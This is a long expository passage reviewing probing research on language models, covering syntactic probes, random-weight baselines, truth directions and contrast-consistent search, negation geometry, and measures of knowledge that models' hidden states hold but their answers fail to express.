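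### Separating a property from its correlates

Word meaning, like word identity, correlates with grammar. In "The dog chased the cat", the meanings of the words suggest that "dog" and "chased" belong together. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) removed such clues by replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in hand-parsed English sentences with invented words that had suitable endings. The paper calls these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The syntax tree stays the same, so a probe that responds only to syntax should do as well on these sentences as on the originals.

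They trained probes on normal sentences and tested them on both kinds. One probe, which learns to recover the links of the tree, lost an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. On BERT it was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline without context. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which is scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances in the tree, did worse. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of a rule that joins each word to its neighbour.

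The drop shows that the probes relied partly on meaning. It is poor evidence that the models lack syntax, because training on ordinary text does not teach a probe to ignore meaning, and invented words are unusual input for the model too. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say that a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense, but they had too few invented words to do this.

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) deal with correlated properties using an Encoding Probe, which reverses the usual direction and predicts the hidden state from features such as the word's fastText vector, its part of speech and its depth in the syntax tree. They remove one group of features, refit the probe and measure how much the share of unexplained variation in the hidden states grows. If part of speech mattered only because it correlates with word identity, removing it while keeping the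 word vectors would leave that share unchanged.

In BERT, removing the syntactic features increased the unexplained share, but removing the word vectors increased it more. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes syntax beyond what the words alone explain. That may be right, but their syntactic features include the word's position and the sentence's length. BERT receives position as part of its input, so some of the effect may not be due to grammar.

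The method's clearest results come from speech models, where they show that a probe's accuracy on a feature can be a poor guide to how much of the hidden state that feature explains. In the base version of wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each from its best layer. Yet speaker identity explained less of the hidden states than the sounds did. In a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers, the top layers consisted almost entirely of speaker information, but an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from them. A feature with more dimensions can explain more, so comparisons between features need care. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25, the vectors' contribution in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original size.

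A correlate can also come from the way researchers collected the data. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict how well an essay's writer knew the language. They used seven models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters and 6,049 learner essays from nine collections in seven languages. They measured how closely the probes' predictions agreed with the official grades, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and that penalises large errors more than small ones.

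The probes averaged 0.587 when the training and test essays came from the same nine collections. A baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length scored 0.446. When the test essays came from a collection not used in training, the probes scored 0.379 and the baseline 0.336, so the probes lost most of their advantage. The data contained many shortcuts. For example, 775 of the 806 Italian essays were at one of two neighbouring levels, so a probe that detected Italian could usually narrow the grade to those two levels.

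The baseline's performance also fell, which suggests that the new collections were harder for other reasons too. Graders used different methods, and five of the nine collections were the only ones in their language, so leaving one out removed that language from the training data. A model may still represent proficiency separately within each language. But in this study, a good score on held-out essays from familiar collections did little to predict performance on a new one.

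### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the neuroscientists had tested so many points that some passed the statistical test by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, since many methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. These methods include probes, as well as sparse autoencoders, which search for concepts without labels.

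Reporting only the best of many tested layers or directions is the easiest mistake to fix, because standard statistical corrections exist for it. A deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well. In the earlier example with two plural and two singular nouns, the directions (2,1) and (1,1) both separated the classes, and we could not tell from those four points which one, if either, the model uses. More data of the same kind may not help. The paper recommends limiting the explanations that researchers allow, for example to simple probes, and reporting all of those that fit the evidence equally well.

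For untrained networks, the paper proposes a formal test. The researcher randomises the network's weights $B$ times, trains a new probe each time, and counts how often the probe does at least as well as on the trained network. The p-value, which estimates how often random weights alone would give such a good result, is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that match or beat the trained one}}{B+1}$$

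With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper uses 100.

On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, linear probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a review was positive much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. Probes can work on random networks because each layer still adds its output to the residual stream, so each word keeps a recognisable vector, and a probe can learn that the vector for "terrible" goes with bad reviews. With so few sentences, the test could also have missed a real difference, and the trained network's advantage did grow in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.

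The paper also repeated part of Gurnee and Tegmark's work on the locations of places, using Pythia-160m, a far smaller model than their Llama 2 models. This time it kept the model's learned starting vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the starting vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end. Much of the information about location was therefore in the vectors for the place names before any layer had processed them. The model learned those vectors in training, so it had still learned the geography, and comparing it with the random-layer baseline measures what the trained layers add.

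### What a probing claim should report

To judge a claim that layer 12 of a model encodes whether a noun is plural, a reader needs to know which texts the nouns came from, which token's hidden state the probe received, what kind of probe it was, and how many layers the researcher tried before choosing layer 12. The researcher should also report how much the score varies across random seeds and samples of data. A difference of half a point between layers 12 and 13 may mean nothing. Voita and Titov found that the random seed determined which of ELMo's two upper layers had the higher accuracy.

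A probe's score should appear alongside the same probe's results on random labels, on the model's starting vectors, and on the same network with random layers. The score of a simple rule, such as "ends in s", is also useful. These checks usually take little compute, because some can reuse saved hidden states and none requires training a new language model. The most informative test set contains nouns on which the likely shortcuts fail, such as "mice" and "lens", taken from a source not used to train the probe.

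The wording of a claim should match the comparison behind it. If the probe does better on layer 12 than on the starting vectors and the random network, the layers have made grammatical number easier to decode. To attribute that to something special about this model, the researcher would also have to probe another model's hidden states. To claim that the model uses the information, they would have to remove it and check whether the model starts writing "the mice is".

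## Probing for whether a statement is true

Researchers can probe for truth in the same way as for grammatical number, using statements labelled true or false instead of nouns labelled singular or plural. The researcher supplies the statements, so the probe tests whether hidden states separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan", not whether the model's own answers are correct. Truth is harder to isolate than number because true statements tend to be more probable as text, more widely believed and more often repeated. A probe could succeed by detecting any of these properties instead of truth.

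### Probes with and without labels

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained one of the first truth probes, a small neural network with three hidden layers. According to *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), the dataset contained 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and inventions. Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, the probes labelled 69 to 88% of the statements correctly, depending on the topic and layer. Each figure comes from the best of ten probes, so the results slightly overstate how well a typical probe performs.

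Researchers can only label statements whose truth they already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and ran the model on it twice, once with "Yes" attached and once with "No". One of the two texts must be true and the other false. The words "Yes" and "No" also affect the hidden states in ways unrelated to truth, so Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and did the same for "No". A linear probe then converts each state into a probability that the text is true, $p_i^+$ for the "Yes" version of question $i$ and $p_i^-$ for the "No" version. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all questions:

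$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p_i^+,\, p_i^-\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would achieve that, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller probability towards zero. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. If it gives 0.5 twice, they are 0 and 0.25. Neither loss depends on the correct answers, so CCS cannot determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

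Across five models and ten data sets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. CCS also stayed accurate when prompts were misleading. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. The wrong answers mostly had little effect on the other models, so this result comes from one model.

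### Why the CCS losses do not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the question can satisfy both losses. Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to do so. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if a question contains the letter "z" and 0 if it does not. A probe with $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$ always gives probabilities that add up to 1, and one of them is always 0. Both losses are therefore zero, although the probabilities don't depend on whether the statement is true.

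The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS did well at deciding whether a film review was positive when the prompts were ordinary. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and in many training runs CCS perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. The runs differed only in the probe's random starting values.

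In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This is weaker evidence against CCS than the experiment with random words, because the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. A speaker in that story who says "I think it is positive" would arguably be right to follow her.

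*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to an assumption behind CCS. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, and CCS then relies on truth being the next most prominent. CCS's two losses may also contribute little. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that just using the direction along which the paired states differ most is 97 to 98% as effective as CCS.

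Levinstein and Herrmann had similar trouble with plain sentences and their negations. On LLaMA 30b, CCS reached a low loss but only 50 to 57% accuracy. In two of the three layers they tested, the probe gave sentences without "not" an average probability of at least 0.97 and sentences with "not" an average below 0.04, so it had learned to detect negation. These figures are for a probe with a hidden layer. Subtracting the average activations makes this shortcut much harder for a linear probe to learn.

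### Negation and the two-dimensional account

The supervised probes also failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on ordinary statements and tested them on negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy was 37 to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53 to 60%.

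In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) got much better transfer with simpler statements and larger models. They wrote statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and took hidden states from Llama 2 models at the full stop. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers labelled over 95% of the statements about Spanish words correctly. The two sets have little in common except that some statements in each are true. Training on statements together with their opposites also improved transfer, presumably because it cancelled features that correlate with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other.

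Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failures on negation by saying that true and false statements separate in a plane, not along a single line. One direction in the plane, $t_G$, separates true from false whether or not the statement contains "not". Along the other, $t_P$, negated statements separate the opposite way round. Their account amounts to

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

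where $\mu$ is a constant, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements finds the direction $t_G + t_P$. Apart from a constant, it gives a negated statement the score

$$\tau\,(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = \tau\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the probe classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If they are equally long, it performs at chance on negated statements. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets a probe find $t_G$ itself, and a classifier based on this idea separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

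Whether probes fail on negated statements also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They also checked that the direction the probes found came from the model's training. On statements about animals, AUROC was 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights and 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights. However, they compared models at one layer each, and later work shows that the choice of layer can determine whether a probe succeeds on negation.

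### Layers, counting and arithmetic

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four instruction-tuned models, two from the Llama 3 series (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion). They used nine tasks in three groups, with later tasks in each group taking more steps to check.

| Group | Task | Example of a true statement |
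|---|---|---|
| Facts | One fact | Paris is in France |
| Facts | One negated fact | Paris is not in Australia |
| Facts | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| Counting | One count, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| Counting | One count, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Munich, Athens, Berlin, Paris, Rome |
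| Counting | Two counts, six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Munich, Athens, Berlin, Paris, Rome, Boston |
| Arithmetic | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Arithmetic | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Arithmetic | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on single facts was almost perfect on other single facts from layer 4 onward. On negated facts, the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 at layers 4 to 10, meaning it scored nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. It began to classify negated facts correctly in the middle layers. Testing only on single facts would not have shown that the probe worked better at layer 16 than at layer 6.

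The formula above predicts this change if $t_P$ is stronger in early layers and $t_G$ in later ones, which is what Poulis and colleagues measured. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, whose share was falling. The two-dimensional account therefore seems to describe one stage in the model's processing. Bao and colleagues had also used layer 12 of the base version of this model, so the failures on two of their topics may be due more to that layer than to the model as a whole.

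The arithmetic and longer counting tasks became decodable much later in the network. Counting over two cities behaved like the factual tasks, probably because the model can check the two cities separately without counting. Performance dropped with three cities, and lengthening the list to four or five made little further difference. At layer 25, a probe trained and tested on five-city lists had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on five-city lists.

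Performance declined similarly on arithmetic. Probes trained on one operation did well on new examples of the same kind, worse on two operations and worse still on three. Even probes trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three. Yet at layer 25, the one-operation probe transferred to the three factual tasks with an average AUROC of 0.96. The limits on counting and multi-step arithmetic appeared in all four models.

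Poulis and colleagues then put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the factual tasks, the new truth directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones. Transfer from arithmetic to facts improved, reaching 1.0 for the one-operation probe and 0.96 for the two-operation probe, but transfer to the longer counting tasks stayed poor. Removing only "Answer:" largely restored the original direction. The model outputs its answer right after "Answer:", so the probe may partly be detecting that upcoming answer. Replacing the question with a meaningless sentence shifted the direction less and did not improve transfer.

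It is unclear whether the probes failed on the harder tasks because the models represent truth differently there or because the models could not work out the answers. Poulis and colleagues did not measure how accurately the models answered. They argue that an AUROC of 0.82 on five-city lists shows the model can do the task, but one would also expect 0.82 from a model that often miscounts. The harder statements were also longer, and the probes used only the last token, so they would have missed information held elsewhere.

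### How a truth direction could form during training

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) develops the explanation that Li and Kim considered for grammaticality, that true and false statements each cluster together in training text. On a page that has just called the moon landing a hoax, for example, "the Earth is flat" is more likely than usual to follow, so a model that tracks truth can better predict the text.

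They tested the idea on a one-layer transformer with attention and no MLP block. Each training example has four tokens, such as "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability $\rho$ both capitals are correct, and otherwise both are random. If the first pair is correct, the model should be confident that "Rome" follows "Italy". If the first pair is wrong, it should spread its prediction over all the capitals. When there are many capitals, tracking truth reduces the loss on the fourth token by

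$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits, which is largest when half the examples are true.

With the trained weights, when attention processes "France", it adds a prediction of "Paris" and subtracts the vector for "France". When it processes "Paris", it adds the vector for "France" and subtracts the prediction of "Paris". These contributions cancel, at least partly, for "France Paris" but not for "France Rome", because "Rome" adds the vector for "Italy" and subtracts the prediction of "Rome". A true pair therefore leaves a shorter vector than a false one.

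Normalisation then rescales every vector to the same length. After a true pair, this magnifies whatever else the vector contains, including the prediction for the second country, which makes the model more confident in that prediction. It also turns the difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the toy model's states at the first capital are linearly separable with normalisation but not without it.

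In a version with 512 subjects and 99% true examples, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. Small transformers with MLP blocks, trained on pairs of English sentences from CounterFact, also learned the facts before the truth direction.

The evidence that real text has the required pattern is weaker. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly denies two events would count as containing two falsehoods. A test on Llama-3-8B fits the hypothesis better. The correct answer to a factual prompt was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two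 true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one way a truth direction could arise and do not claim that large models use it.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A two-class probe must label every statement true or false, even if the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue for a third class, "neither". The examples in this class are statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Two-class probes often confidently labelled the statements about invented things true or false, even when given a way to abstain.

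Their method trains one probe for each class against the other two and combines the results. It also considers every token, because the truth of a statement may be easiest to decode at the word that settles it. This method classified statements more accurately than the two-class probes and transferred better to new topics. However, the third class may partly reflect unfamiliar names. A probe that detected made-up words would separate "Staakess" from Paris without measuring whether the model has evidence about a claim. Real but obscure cities would make a stricter test.

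Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposites inside the models, because the "true" and "false" probes did not point in exactly opposite directions. But adding a third class could cause this even if truth and falsehood were opposites. Suppose the average states were (1,0) for true statements, (−1,0) for false ones and (0,1) for neither, so that true and false are exact opposites. Subtracting the average of the other two classes from the true and false averages gives (1.5, −0.5) as the "true" direction and (−1.5, −0.5) as the "false" direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.8 instead of −1. The result is better evidence of a separate signal for the invented statements than of an asymmetry between truth and falsehood.

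*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that a single truth axis is enough to separate true statements from false ones. In small models, the larger the share of facts the model could not produce, the more a full linear probe outperformed that axis.

### Truth, plausibility or agreement with typical text

If truth directions only measured plausibility, meaning how probable a statement is as text, they should fail when true statements are improbable. Marks and Tegmark's negated statements test this. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, so the probability of negated statements about cities correlated negatively with their truth (r = −0.63). Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on such data, whereas probes trained on true and false statements could transfer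 to it. Plausibility is therefore a poor explanation for the direction in the middle layers of capable models. It remains a good explanation for early layers, where the reversal on negated facts is what a probe would produce if it detected only the association between Paris and France.

Agreement with typical text is harder to rule out, because nearly all texts are correct about simple facts. Marks and Tegmark accept that their data cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann list other candidates, such as "true and easily verified online", and doubt that better data can eliminate them all, since researchers can only label statements that are fairly uncontroversial. In the toy model, truth and agreement with typical text are the same, because the "true" attribute is defined as the one that usually follows the subject in training, so "Sydney" would count as true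 if most training texts named it as Australia's capital.

Still, the probes cannot depend only on whether a statement appeared in the training text. Few texts contain "Paris is not in Australia" or any particular sum of two-digit numbers, yet middle- and late-layer probes classify both, and a direction learned from sums also works for cities. The evidence best fits a direction that tracks whether a statement agrees with what the model can recall or work out in a step or two. What the model recalls comes from its training text, so such a direction would also follow common errors the model has learned. Popular misconceptions would test this, especially those whose corrections also appear in the training text, because the common claim and the true one differ.

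## What the model answers compared with what its hidden states contain

Truth probes classify statements that researchers have written. Researchers can also test whether a model's hidden states separate its own right answers from its wrong ones better than its outputs do. If so, the model contains some knowledge that it fails to express. This test requires a definition of knowledge that applies to both outputs and hidden states, but the early definitions covered only outputs.

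### Knowledge measured from answers

Petroni and colleagues proposed LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test with one template for each relation, such as "[X] was born in [Y]". The researcher inserts the subject [X], and the model predicts [Y]. The model gets no further training, so a correct answer must come from what it had already learned or from a lucky guess.

When each relation has only one template, a wrong answer may be due to the template's wording. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues therefore wrote several phrasings of each relation and measured how often a model gave the same answer across them. BERT and similar models often changed their answers. A model can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always naming Lyon as the capital of France. But if a model is right under one phrasing and wrong under another, we can't tell from a single prompt whether it knows the fact.

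### Encoded facts that models fail to recall

A model may answer wrongly because it never learned a fact, or because it learned the fact but cannot produce it when asked that question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases using only model outputs, which let them study closed models. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

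To test whether a model had encoded a fact, the study gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer should appear, typically about 100 words. The model had to continue the text or, in a second version, answer a question placed after it. Both tasks resemble the context in which the fact probably appeared during training. To test whether the model knew the fact, the study asked two phrasings of the direct question ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two of the reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"), all without the article.

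Each model answered each question eight times, and the grade for question $q$ was

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ and $i_q$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. A fact counted as encoded if the grade was above 0.5 on at least one of the two article tasks. It counted as known if the grade was above 0.5 on all four questions.

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% directly. Reasoning at length before answering cut the failures to 11 or 12%. It recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and only 5 to 20% of those not encoded. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 to 27 billion parameters cut the share of unencoded facts from 85% to 23%, while the share of encoded facts that the model could not directly recall grew to as much as 40%. Calderon and colleagues conclude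 that recall is now the bottleneck for the strongest models, at least for the relatively prominent facts found in Wikipedia.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all of the other four. Suppose a model passed each of the six tests on a random 90% of facts, independently of the others. It would have encoded $1 - 0.1^2$ = 99% of the facts but known only $0.9^4$, or about 66%, even though recall was no harder than completion. The same arithmetic exaggerates the difference between common and rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-visited fifth and 63.3% of those from the least-visited fifth.

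The results for each type of question are better evidence. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones, so it failed on about one encoded fact in six even when the question ran in the same direction as the article. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer. But with four bands to choose from, a model that stored the link in only one direction could also find the answer by working forwards from each band to its first venue.

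### Recognising an answer without producing it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compare how well models produce an answer with how well they recognise one, and call the difference the generation–verification gap. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The training text contained ten paraphrases of each fact and no questions. They then tested generation by asking the models to name the cure, and verification by checking whether the models accepted the right cure and rejected a wrong one.

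The models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. At some stages, verification was well above chance while generation was near zero. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed but verification declined more slowly and levelled off higher, possibly because the two question formats depend on partly separate parameters.

In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the cure in the training text with a new one. When asked for the cure, the models named the new one, but when asked to check each cure, they accepted both. This is not surprising, because the training text contained no statement that the old cure was wrong. A model's "yes" is therefore weak evidence that it has singled out one answer as correct.

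Davidson and colleagues also tested frontier models on real facts. GPT 5.4 produced the correct final score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score to verify, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones, averaging 84%. The 34-point difference overstates the gap, because random yes-or-no answers would be right 50% of the time, while a random guess at an exact score would almost always be wrong. Rescaling verification so that guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100% lowers it to 68% and the difference to 18 points. Partial knowledge also helps more with verification. A model that has stored only which team won can reject any score in which the other team wins.

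In these tests, more reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how often models answered correctly, whereas Calderon and colleagues found large benefits from reasoning. This may be because Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Davidson and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning. The kind of fact tested may also matter. Thinking about Oasis may bring up related facts that lead to the venue, but little that a model could recall about a basketball game leads to its exact score.

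### Hidden knowledge and how to measure it

A model that accepts two rival answers may still favour one of them, so it is more informative to compare the answers directly. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

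Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$ to question $q$, and $S$ is any method of scoring answers with the model. The term in the sum is 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. $K$ is close to an AUROC computed separately for each question, except that a tie counts as a failure.

The same definition applies whether the scoring method uses the model's outputs or its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states gives a higher average $K$ than every score based on its outputs, by a statistically significant margin.

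The paper gives a real example from Gemma 2 9B, for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows three scores for each of six candidate answers. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer. The second is the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The third is the output of a linear probe on the hidden state for the question and answer together.

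| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

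Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. By probability of generation, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks last, so $K$ is 3/8. By probability of "True", "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" ranks above two, so $K$ is 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so its $K$ is 1. But $K$ measures only the ranking, and the probe gives both correct answers a probability below 0.5, so as a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 it would have called every candidate wrong.

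The full study used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families, and about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and had another language model judge which were correct. If the sample did not include the answer listed in their database, which happened for 64% of questions, they added it.

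The probes were trained on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model answered correctly, so that its hidden states would probably contain the information. Each training pair consisted of the model's own correct answer and a wrong answer sampled from the same model.

The probe had the highest average $K$ for all four relations in all three models. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, which is like a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The advantage was 57% in Gemma but only 14% in Llama. The probability of "True" was always the best output-based score, and it did particularly well in Llama. This agrees with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models can check facts that they cannot produce.

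For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only the cases where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%.

The probe was probably not just detecting how probable each answer was. The correct answers in its training data were all the model's own first choices, so a probe that relied on probability would have ranked a never-sampled answer low. But the added answer was the only candidate the model had not generated, so the probe might have favoured something about its form, such as the use of a full official name. The probe was not directly trained to do this, since the model generated both answers in each training pair.

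A more general weakness is that the study tried only three output-based scores, although hidden knowledge is defined by comparison with every possible one. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, whereas the method that prompted the model for "True" was not. A better prompt, or one with examples, might narrow the gap. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some hidden knowledge may be facts that a model would recall in a suitable context.

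The models' ordinary answers were correct on 21.2% of questions. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing the answer. Even then, the probe's first choice was wrong on about two-thirds of the questions, so most of the facts that these models got wrong were not hidden in a form that the probe could use.

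*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that the gap between what five models' hidden states contain and which option they choose was much smaller on tests of factual knowledge than on tests of reasoning, truthfulness and bias. This fits the idea that much of the difficulty with facts lies in producing the answer, which a multiple-choice question already supplies.

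### Predicting a model's errors from another model

Hidden states can also help predict whether a model will answer correctly before it starts to answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the end-of-question hidden states of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia predicted success on other factual questions but did poorly on mathematics.

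Such a probe might detect something about the model, for example whether it has recalled the relevant fact, or it might detect only that the question is hard. Most models would struggle to name the record label of an obscure band, so a probe could predict failure on that question without any information about what this particular model knows.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, distinguished between these explanations by giving the same question to a second model and training a probe on that model's hidden states to predict whether the first would answer correctly. If the first model's hidden states contain private information about its own success, a probe trained on them should predict this better than a probe trained on the second model's. The researchers predicted the correctness of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in turn, using three sets of factual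 questions and two of mathematical ones.

On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no general advantage over another model's in predicting its success. Only Gemma's own states did better on factual questions, by about 0.02 AUROC. Gemma's states were usually also the best at predicting the other two models' success, so they may just have contained more information about the questions.

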